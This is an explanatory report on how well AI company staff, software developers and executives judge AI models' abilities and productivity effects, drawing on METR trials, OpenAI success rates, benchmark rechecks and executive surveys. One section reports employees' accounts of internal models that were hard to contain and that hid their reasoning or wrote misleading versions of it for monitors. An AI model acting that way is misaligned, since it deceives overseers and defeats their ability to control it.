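If a 40× productivity uplift doubles the pace of progress, then 40^*a* = 2, and *a* = ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.19. Staff who are four times as productive would then speed up progress by about 30%, since 4^0.19 is about 1.3.

Two earlier estimates fit this formula well. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 16 staff estimated productivity gains averaging 152%, or about 2.5×. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were speeding up the company's work by perhaps 15–20% overall. The formula converts 2.5× into 1.19×, or a 19% gain, which is within Amodei's range. This suggests that the company's leaders were not confusing their staff's productivity with progress, though it doesn't show that either estimate is right, since both come from inside Anthropic.

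But the result depends heavily on the 40× figure. If an uplift of 8× were enough to double the pace, *a* would be one third and 4× uplift would mean about 1.6× progress. The survey result alone is not enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

### When Anthropic may have been too cautious

Evidence from later in the year suggests that a company can also understate what its models do. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR used the private report to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator, and suggested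 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR itself concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3× or 3×, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers.

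The formula gives a rough way to compare the staff's 4× with METR's 2×, although the two measure different things. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone was making progress about 1.8 times as fast. With Anthropic's 40× assumption, that would require a productivity uplift of about 23×, a big jump from the 4× that staff reported in the spring. With the 8× assumption, it would require only about 6×, which is easier to believe. This is a reason to think that Anthropic's April conversion understated AI's effect on progress.

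METR's result is not strong evidence because it changes so much with the method. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4×. At 1.4×, Anthropic's conversion holds up well, since it would require uplift of only about 4.4×. METR's measure also covers tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not apply to messier work.

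Outsiders cannot tell from the published evidence whether AI companies' staff overestimate what they build. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

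METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A company benefits from a high estimate of a model's abilities when it wants to attract customers or investors, but from a low one when a high estimate would require more precautions under its safety policy. There is no proof that either incentive affected Anthropic's figures. But someone checking a developer's judgement should look for errors in both directions, particularly when the company is deciding whether a model has crossed one of its own thresholds.

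### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

A company can rely less on opinion by recording what happens when staff give work to a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an early attempt to do this. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded in sessions with its researchers. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

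OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), extended the figures to October. Agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Staff who thought their agents had become much more useful in 2026 were right, but anyone who expected to hand over half a day's work and leave the agent to finish it alone was usually wrong. Tasks that an agent did not complete alone could still succeed, because people often stepped in to help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

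The results also differed greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. This could explain much of the disagreement in staff surveys, because some researchers may spend their time on work that agents do well and others on work they do badly. Even an accurate account of one researcher's experience could therefore mislead people about the model's overall ability.

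These success rates are better evidence than a survey, but OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. A classifier can mistake work that looks finished for work that succeeded. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would rise even without improvement in the model. The rate would understate an improvement if better agents encouraged researchers to hand over harder work. Testing each new model on the same tasks would avoid this selection problem, though researchers would have to replace tasks as they became too easy.

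The September report also shows that an accurate claim can sound like more than it is. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates are consistent with that definition because it allows for human help, but an employer might expect a human intern to finish more than 35% of day-long tasks without assistance. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge the results, and that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its measures of coding and experiments.

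### Do published test scores hold up?

Developers also make claims that anyone with access to the released model can check, such as its score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. The research group Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with the one Epoch measured itself.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
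| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error measures how far Epoch AI's result might be from the model's true score by chance. None of the differences is larger than one standard error, and statisticians usually treat a gap as significant only if it is at least about two standard errors. Epoch AI therefore found no sign that developers were inflating these scores.

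The test could have missed a small exaggeration, because a developer would have had to add roughly four to six points for Epoch AI to call the difference significant. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, but the average gap is only about two thirds of a point, which could easily be chance. For Mistral, one of the two exceptions, Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's result that the company had endorsed, because Mistral had not published its own.

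The comparison is good evidence that developers usually report this kind of result honestly, but it does not show that they choose fairly which results to report. A company can publish accurate scores on ten tests where its model leads and leave out ten where it does not. The comparison also covers only one test and models released up to 2025.

A developer's claim is more trustworthy when outsiders can check it. The GPQA Diamond benchmark has fixed answers, so a company that exaggerated its score would risk an embarrassing correction within days. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its staff survey, so anyone who exaggerates in it runs no such risk.

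### The best of 27 variants

Choosing which scores to publish can also mislead, even when every score is genuine. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies like to quote. The researchers found that some developers could test many private variants of a model on the site and make public only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it launched Llama 4.

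Suppose that all 27 variants were equally good, and that each one's score differed from its true level only by a random error that averages zero. The developer publishes the highest score. If the errors follow a bell curve, that score will on average be two standard deviations above the true level. A single variant would have only about a 2% chance of scoring that high.

On a test like GPQA Diamond, where a standard error of 2.5 points is typical, the best of 27 identical models could appear five points better than it was. In practice the boost would probably be smaller, because every variant would answer the same questions and share some of the same luck. None of the eight models in Epoch AI's comparison had a published score five points too high, so the comparison gives no sign that developers were using this trick heavily.

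Staff who ran such a test could fool themselves as well as the public. They would see 27 real scores, pick the highest and believe they had found the best version. The winner's luck will not carry over to a second test, so anyone who selects a variant on one set of votes or questions should report its score on another. Developers could also publish how many variants they tried.

The variants in a real contest differ in quality, so some of the winner's advantage will be genuine. But that advantage may be narrow. A variant that wins votes by writing long, friendly answers is better at pleasing the site's visitors, and may not be better at anything else.

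### Insiders who expected too little

Some of the best-known mistakes by insiders were underestimates. ChatGPT's makers apparently underestimated the demand for it, although they presumably knew how well the model could answer questions. This may have happened because, after months of working with a model, its makers remember its failures and stop noticing what would amaze a newcomer. Working with a model before its release therefore does not always make people more enthusiastic about it.

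Insiders can also underestimate a model's abilities. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card describes two testing errors. During the research tests, a bug limited some models to a fifth of the text they could have handled at once. Anthropic repeated the tests of the earlier Opus 4.6 to see whether the bug had affected its scores. In a hacking benchmark, grading errors marked successful answers as wrong.

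Mistakes in testing tend to lower a model's score. A broken tool, a short time limit or a badly written instruction can stop a capable model from succeeding, but few mistakes make a weak model succeed at a hard task. Cheating by the model can raise its score, but testers look for cheating and have a fair chance of noticing it. A disappointing result often looks like an ordinary limitation of the model, so testers might not investigate it.

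The problem is probably getting worse as fewer tests are hard enough for new models. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's collection were too easy to give a precise measure of Mythos Preview's capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) found in November that public models were also becoming harder to measure. Developers will have to rely on staff opinion more often, even though METR has found such opinions hard to calibrate.

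### The alarm among staff in November 2026

By late 2026, some staff were more worried about their models than proud of them. On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. More than two dozen people described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. They said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

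It would be a mistake to treat this testimony as a measurement. The sources are anonymous and are not a random sample of the two companies' thousands of employees. People who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who are not. "Many employees" could mean a majority or a few dozen. The article also gave no figures for how often the models had escaped or misled a monitor, so outsiders cannot compare these models with the ones customers already use.

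Still, two dozen people are hard to dismiss, especially since they have little to gain financially from saying that their company's best product is unsafe to sell. They were also criticizing their own executives, and some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. This makes it less likely that "too powerful to release" was a boast about their work.

Outsiders can check part of what they said. A mathematician at Anthropic had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof supports the claim that the internal models are far ahead of the public ones, but neither it nor the companies' replies show whether the internal models can be controlled. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

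### Scoring insiders' forecasts

AI companies' staff seem to exaggerate particular successes and perhaps their own productivity, but official estimates of a model's effect on research may have been too low. The evidence so far therefore does not show that staff overestimate their models in general. A better answer would require staff to make testable predictions.

A developer could ask staff to record forecasts before each release, then score them a few months later. Somebody other than the forecasters should determine the answers. For example, staff could predict the model's score on a test that an outside evaluator is still writing, the share of a fixed set of week-long tasks it will complete without help, or whether customers will report a serious fault that the company has not found. The four staff who gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of replacing a junior colleague made a forecast of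 this sort, but it would be hard to score without an agreed test of what counts as replacing someone.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an employee gives ten claims about a model a 90% chance each, and six come true. Because of this overconfidence, the employee's average score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would get by answering 50% every time.

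Outsiders should answer the same questions, because a poor score might only mean that AI is hard to predict. If staff with early access did no better than informed outsiders, their opinion of a model would deserve little extra weight. If they did much better, developers would have a strong argument for trusting their own people. An independent body should hold the forecasts until they are scored. Otherwise a company could publish only the accurate ones, which is the same problem as with the 27 variants.

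To measure productivity, a company would need an experiment rather than forecasts. Staff could use the new model on a random half of their tasks and an older one on the rest, much as researchers have done with software developers. To test claims about research contributions, reviewers could rate a random sample of ideas without knowing which came from the model.

None of this would take much staff time. Eighteen people answering 20 questions would produce 360 forecasts per release. They would be less informative than 360 independent forecasts, since one surprising result could make nearly everyone wrong on the same question. But several releases would probably be enough to show whether a company's staff tend to guess too high.

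## Can software developers judge how much AI helps them?

Much of what AI companies learn from early access consists of software developers' impressions after a few days. Engineers at Shopify and bolt.new, for example, tried Claude Opus 4.6 on real work and told Anthropic how it went. They could see whether the model had fixed a bug, but any estimate of the time it saved is partly a guess, because they did the job only once and couldn't see how long it would have taken without the model.

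To check developers' guesses about how much AI helps them, researchers have to time the work as well as ask about it. METR did both in early 2025 and found that the developers were wrong about whether AI was helping at all.

### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

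The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each on average. For each job, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then allowed AI for 136 jobs and ruled it out for 110. Listing the jobs before the toss matters because a developer with AI might otherwise split one job into three and appear to have done more.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

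The results are easiest to compare for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. Because the study had so few participants, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. Even if the slowdown were only 2%, the developers' belief would be off by 22 percentage points.

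The developers' forecasts of how long each job would take matched the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 both with and without AI. But they misjudged how much AI helped them, and their judgment barely improved after months of using it.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and it did poorly on big, old projects with unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. Overoptimism probably made the slowdown worse, since developers who knew AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

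The reason the belief persisted is less clear. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter.

This result covers early-2025 tools used by experts on code they knew well. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, though the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of practice. They warned that AI might speed up work on small new projects, and that better AI might speed up even these developers.

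Developers do not always overestimate how much AI helps them. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Their estimate may still have been right, because the confidence interval for the measured gain ran from 21% to 89%.

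### The trial that developers avoided

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the trial had not gone well. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the earlier trial.

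AI cut the returning developers' time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its trial measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would take it away for half their tasks. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

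Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take only two hours each. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. But in a trial where a coin toss decides whether AI is allowed on each job, the developer leaves out the two jobs where AI helps most, to avoid having to do them by hand. The trial then measures only the other eight, where AI saves 10%. The coin toss can't correct for this because the developer removed those two jobs beforehand.

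The bias is this large only if developers can tell which jobs suit AI, because otherwise the jobs they held back might have been much like the rest. Developers can overestimate AI's average benefit and still know where it helps most, so METR's explanation is plausible.

The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and could not say how many hours each had taken. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit of AI had grown.

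The trial provides even less evidence about developers' judgement. Some developers reported very large gains, but METR's published results do not include their average estimate of how much AI helped, which could be compared with the measured times. The gap between estimated and measured effects that METR found in early 2025 could have closed or widened since.

### Why three times as fast is not three times as valuable

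Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they measure only what people believe. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working 3× as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the median answers were only 1.4× to 2×.

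AI can make someone work much faster without adding much value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week making a small website with AI. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours, 30 times as long. If the other 36 hours of work are unchanged, the week's output would have taken 156 hours by hand, so the academic is working 3.9× as fast. But the website may be worth very little, which is why the academic would never have spent three weeks making it by hand.

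Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, express this as an inequality:

speed gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed gain on new tasks

Old tasks are the ones a person would have chosen without AI, and new tasks are the ones they choose with it. The gain in value is at least the speed gain on old tasks, because the person could have used AI to do more of the same work. It is at most the speed gain on new tasks, because without AI they could have done a smaller amount of the new work but would have chosen something else. Both limits assume that people choose their tasks sensibly and that twice as much work is worth twice as much. For the academic with the website, the gain in value is between 1× and 3.9×.

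A vague question about productivity could get an answer from either end of that range. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff tend to think about their new tasks when they answer, in which case the 4× they reported with Claude Mythos Preview would overstate the model's value. Epoch AI similarly treats its own estimates of the time AI saves engineers as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

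The survey's value figures may also be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least 10× on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. It was suspicious of two other claims. Only one person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, and METR thought those agents had increased the quantity of the work more than its value.

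METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR tentatively thinks this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the kind of work they do. If METR is right, an AI company could improve its early feedback with little effort by telling testers about the trial before asking what they think.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to answer. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This is consistent with a large benefit, but the choice was hypothetical.

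### A company that doubled its code changes

Company records can show what developers produced, regardless of what they believed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes.

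The company reached the target in ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The typical pull request got bigger, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not go up.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. By comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusting for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.5×. The rest of the increase occurred for all developers at once, and could have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI. Other methods gave smaller estimates, and the researchers consider this company close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

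The extra code also meant that each reviewer had to deal with about twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers left comments less often and approved more changes without any. If this let more subtle bugs through, the number of reversed changes would not necessarily reflect them.

Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the later gain came with heavier use, so an early-access trial of a few days could miss much of the benefit. But early testers usually have plenty of experience with AI and may adapt to a new model faster.

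Reviewers described Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as major advances, but after their release the company's AI users did not pull further ahead of colleagues who worked without AI. This is weak evidence against the reviewers, because few developers were still working without AI by then and the company's records do not show who used which model. But it shows that an improvement testers are sure they noticed can be hard to detect.

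### From code to finished software

Doubling the number of code changes does not necessarily double the amount of software that reaches customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected.

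The researchers estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone. This effect shrank at nearly every step towards a finished product.

| Stage of production | Output with AI, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
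| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for release. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (zero would mean that it could not replace human work at all). In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and people do no extra work at the next stage, then

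output of the next stage = (*θA*⁻³ + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

as a multiple of what it was before. Here *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next stage depends on the code it receives rather than on human effort. If *θ* is one half, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck at 718 companies. Agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

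More releases may not mean more value either. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common on four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but that total use of new apps had not increased. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and it could miss improvements in quality that do not lead to more releases.

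A developer who claims to write three times as much code with a new model may therefore be right, but this does not mean that the developer's company will ship three times as much software.

### How wrong are developers likely to be?

The best evidence that developers misjudge how much AI helps them is still the early-2025 trial, in which they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has compared the same developers' estimates with measured results on the same real work. The output studies include no estimates from developers, so they can't show whether developers judge accurately.

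The wider research also suggests that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of coding assistants, found that results based on people's perceptions were more often positive than objective measurements were. But the studies looked at different people, tools and outcomes, so this difference doesn't measure how much a typical developer overestimates the help.

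The 40-point overestimate in METR's trial doesn't necessarily apply to every claim that developers make today, because the trial tested tools that needed constant attention, whereas current agents can work alone for hours. Developers may find it easier to judge the benefit when an agent finishes a whole job while they do something else. They may also find it harder if they run several agents at once and lose track of the time they spend on each.

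The results are even less informative about staff at AI companies, whom none of these trials studied. They often work on newer code and know the models better, but also have more reason to hope that the models are good. Their bottlenecks may differ too. When METR studied Anthropic this autumn, it found no obvious barrier to AI speeding up the company's research further over the next year, according to Lorica. METR would like AI companies to run its survey on their own staff, and to ask managers or productivity researchers the questions about value instead of relying on employees' views of their own work.

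### A trial for early testers

In November, METR tested a design in which nobody had to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave everyone the same task, which was to make a model-training program run faster. They randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. Because the task was fixed and everyone had AI, participants couldn't hold back a favourite job and had little reason to refuse to take part.

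An AI company could use the same approach during early access. Each tester would do several fixed jobs in random order, some with the new model and some with its predecessor, without being told which. Afterwards the tester would estimate how much faster the new model had been, and the company would compare that with the recorded times. Other developers could grade the work without knowing which model the tester had used. Some testers would recognize the new model by its style, so the company should ask every tester to guess which model they had used and check whether those who guessed correctly were more enthusiastic.

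The number of testers limits what such a trial can detect. Suppose completion times on the same job typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.8, and each tester uses only one model. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 17 testers per model to detect a 1.8× speed-up four times out of five, and about 170 per model to detect a 1.2× speed-up equally often. Letting each tester use both models would reduce these numbers, but a handful of invited developers could still miss a modest improvement or perceive one that isn't there.

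Fixed tasks would measure speed but not value. If the company also chose its early customers by lottery, it could look for gains in value by comparing their later releases with those of the firms that missed out.

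## How adopting firms give executives early access, and what executives report

Companies that buy AI also introduce it gradually. A developer may show unreleased models to a customer's leaders in the hope of a sale. The customer's executives or a small technical team then try a product, and if they like it, the rest of the staff get it. The order varies, and few companies have published how long their executives had a model before other staff. Most of the models are already on sale by the time executives try them, so this is mostly not early access in the strict sense. The executives' judgment still matters, because they often decide whether thousands of other people will use the product.

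### From executive previews to the whole staff

In March 2026 a data leak revealed that Anthropic was planning an invitation-only retreat for the heads of European companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the guests would spend two days at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside, hear from lawmakers about how businesses were adopting AI, and "experience unreleased Claude capabilities". The retreat was part of a drive to sell Claude to large companies, and Anthropic said it had hosted a series of such events over the past year.

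Some companies start with engineers rather than executives. Seismic, which makes software for sales teams, has six engineers who work under fewer rules than their colleagues (Lazzaro, 2026, *How Seismic’s AI incubation team became its ultimate AI strategy*). AT&T lets selected teams practise building agents in a protected environment before they have to choose a real use for one (Fierce Network, *Learner’s permits are the secret to AT&T’s internal AI rollout*). Some executives start without a formal programme. Axios' *Your agent prep kit* (2026) reports that more than half of its author's executive team had built personal agents without waiting for the IT department.

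United Rentals, which rents out construction equipment, has an AI agent that answers questions about the business, such as which sales representatives give the biggest discounts. After a three-month pilot, the company's technology chief, Tony Leopold, spent a four-hour session in December 2025 trying to break it. This was the last test before the agent's debut at the annual management meeting in January. By 4 February, thousands of frontline staff in more than 1,600 branches had the agent, according to Kell (2026), in *Why United Rentals’ CTO tried to break his own AI agent*.

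So the wider rollout depended largely on Leopold's confidence in the pilot and in that one session. Four out of five users now give the agent a thumbs up, but that doesn't show whether the branches earn more money with it.

The Spanish bank BBVA bought 3,300 ChatGPT licences in May 2024 and expanded to 11,000 a year later. BBVA said that in the first year, 83% of licence holders used ChatGPT every day, and employees who automated tasks with it reported saving an average of 2.8 hours a week. It cited these figures and strong demand from other departments when explaining the expansion. OpenAI announced that BBVA then decided to extend access to all 120,000 employees. The bank also gave special training to 250 leaders, including the chief executive and the chairman.

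BBVA's first users were probably keener than the rest of the staff. Once 100,000 employees had ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that just over 70% used it at least once a week, well below the 83% who had earlier used it daily. OpenAI still reported that it saved about three hours per employee per week. If that figure covers only users, the average across everyone with access is closer to two hours. A company that predicts the benefit for all its staff from its first volunteers will tend to overestimate it.

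Software companies that sell AI agents describe a similar staged rollout to their own staff. The cloud storage company Box gives a new agent to 25 users before a leader decides whether the whole team should have it, according to its *Pilot programs*. The data company Snowflake expanded one agent to 6,000 users in phases, checking its quality along the way. Snowflake's *From Pilot to 6,000 Users* explains that people who have a bad first experience are hard to win back.

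Executives told Peck (2026), for *AI's anti-change agents*, that most businesses had not worked out what to do after giving staff AI tools. Larger companies seem to be moving faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%.

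### Why a leader's own experience can mislead

A developer that invites chief executives to a retreat will tend to show them what its model does well. An executive might watch it write a good market analysis in two minutes and never see the attempts that failed. The developer can also choose tasks that don't need the messy company data the executive's staff will have to work with later.

Executives also do different work from most of their staff. They read summaries, write messages and prepare for meetings, and language models are good at all of these. Axios' executives built agents connected to their email, to-do lists, goals and meetings. Meta's leaders have been testing whether agents can replace meetings, status reports and routine coordination, according to The Jerusalem Post. Success in those tests would be weak evidence of how well an agent handles an insurance claim or a customer's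 complaint.

An executive may also miss the work that AI creates for others. Suppose a finance director uses AI to write a report in 10 minutes instead of an hour, then sends it to an analyst, who spends 40 minutes checking the figures. The director has saved 50 minutes, but the company has saved only 10. Such checking seems to be common. In a survey by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group, 52% of respondents said AI had increased the time spent reviewing and correcting its output (*AI at Work*, 2026).

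Leaders can be too pessimistic for the same reasons. Someone who uses a chatbot only to edit emails may not know what a coding agent can do for an engineer.

### What nearly 6,000 executives reported

The best evidence on executives comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run three of the four survey panels, which helps them recruit real executives. The American panel doesn't pay its members, and staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta verify who they are.

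Executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, but most used it less than that. About 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. The average is approximate because the researchers counted these groups as 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours. It is also about a year old, and use was rising quickly. The average for British executives rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

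About nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their company over the past three years. On average, they thought it had raised productivity by 0.29%. Over the next three years, they expected an average productivity gain of 1.4% and a 0.7% cut in employment, though 60% expected no effect on productivity. The 1.4% average depends heavily on the 12% who expected a gain of more than 5%, and on the researchers' decision to count each of those answers as 7.5%.

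American executives were more optimistic than those in the other countries. The researchers also put similar questions to about 3,000 American employees.

| | US executives | US employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average AI use per week | 1.7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Expected effect on productivity over three years | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Expected effect on employment over three years | −1.2% | +0.5% |

Zillman (2026), in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They’re hardly using it themselves*, points out that the two groups do not necessarily work for the same companies. Some of the difference could therefore come from the companies rather than from people's rank.

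Nicholas Bloom, one of the survey's authors, offers two explanations for the gap in the forecasts. Employees may be realistic while their bosses "have drunk the Kool Aid", or employees may not see the full picture. Bloom leans towards the second and suspects that executives are "probably more correct".

Simple arithmetic supports Bloom. The survey defines productivity as sales per employee, so expected sales growth is roughly productivity growth plus employment growth. Executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.3% and cut employment by 1.2%, which implies sales growth of about 1.1%. Employees expect it to raise productivity by 0.9% and employment by 0.5%, which implies sales growth of about 1.4%. So employees expect slightly more sales growth than executives do. The two groups disagree mainly about employment, and executives know more about that because they decide whom to hire and fire.

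Employees also gave AI more credit than executives did for improving productivity over the past three years, which suggests that executives are not simply more easily impressed by AI.

Executives' forecasts about AI could still be too high. Yotzov and colleagues checked how well executives had predicted their own companies' growth and found the predictions informative. But in one panel, executives who expected 10 percentage points more sales growth than others saw only about 5 points more. There is no similar record yet for AI forecasts.

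### Do executives save more time?

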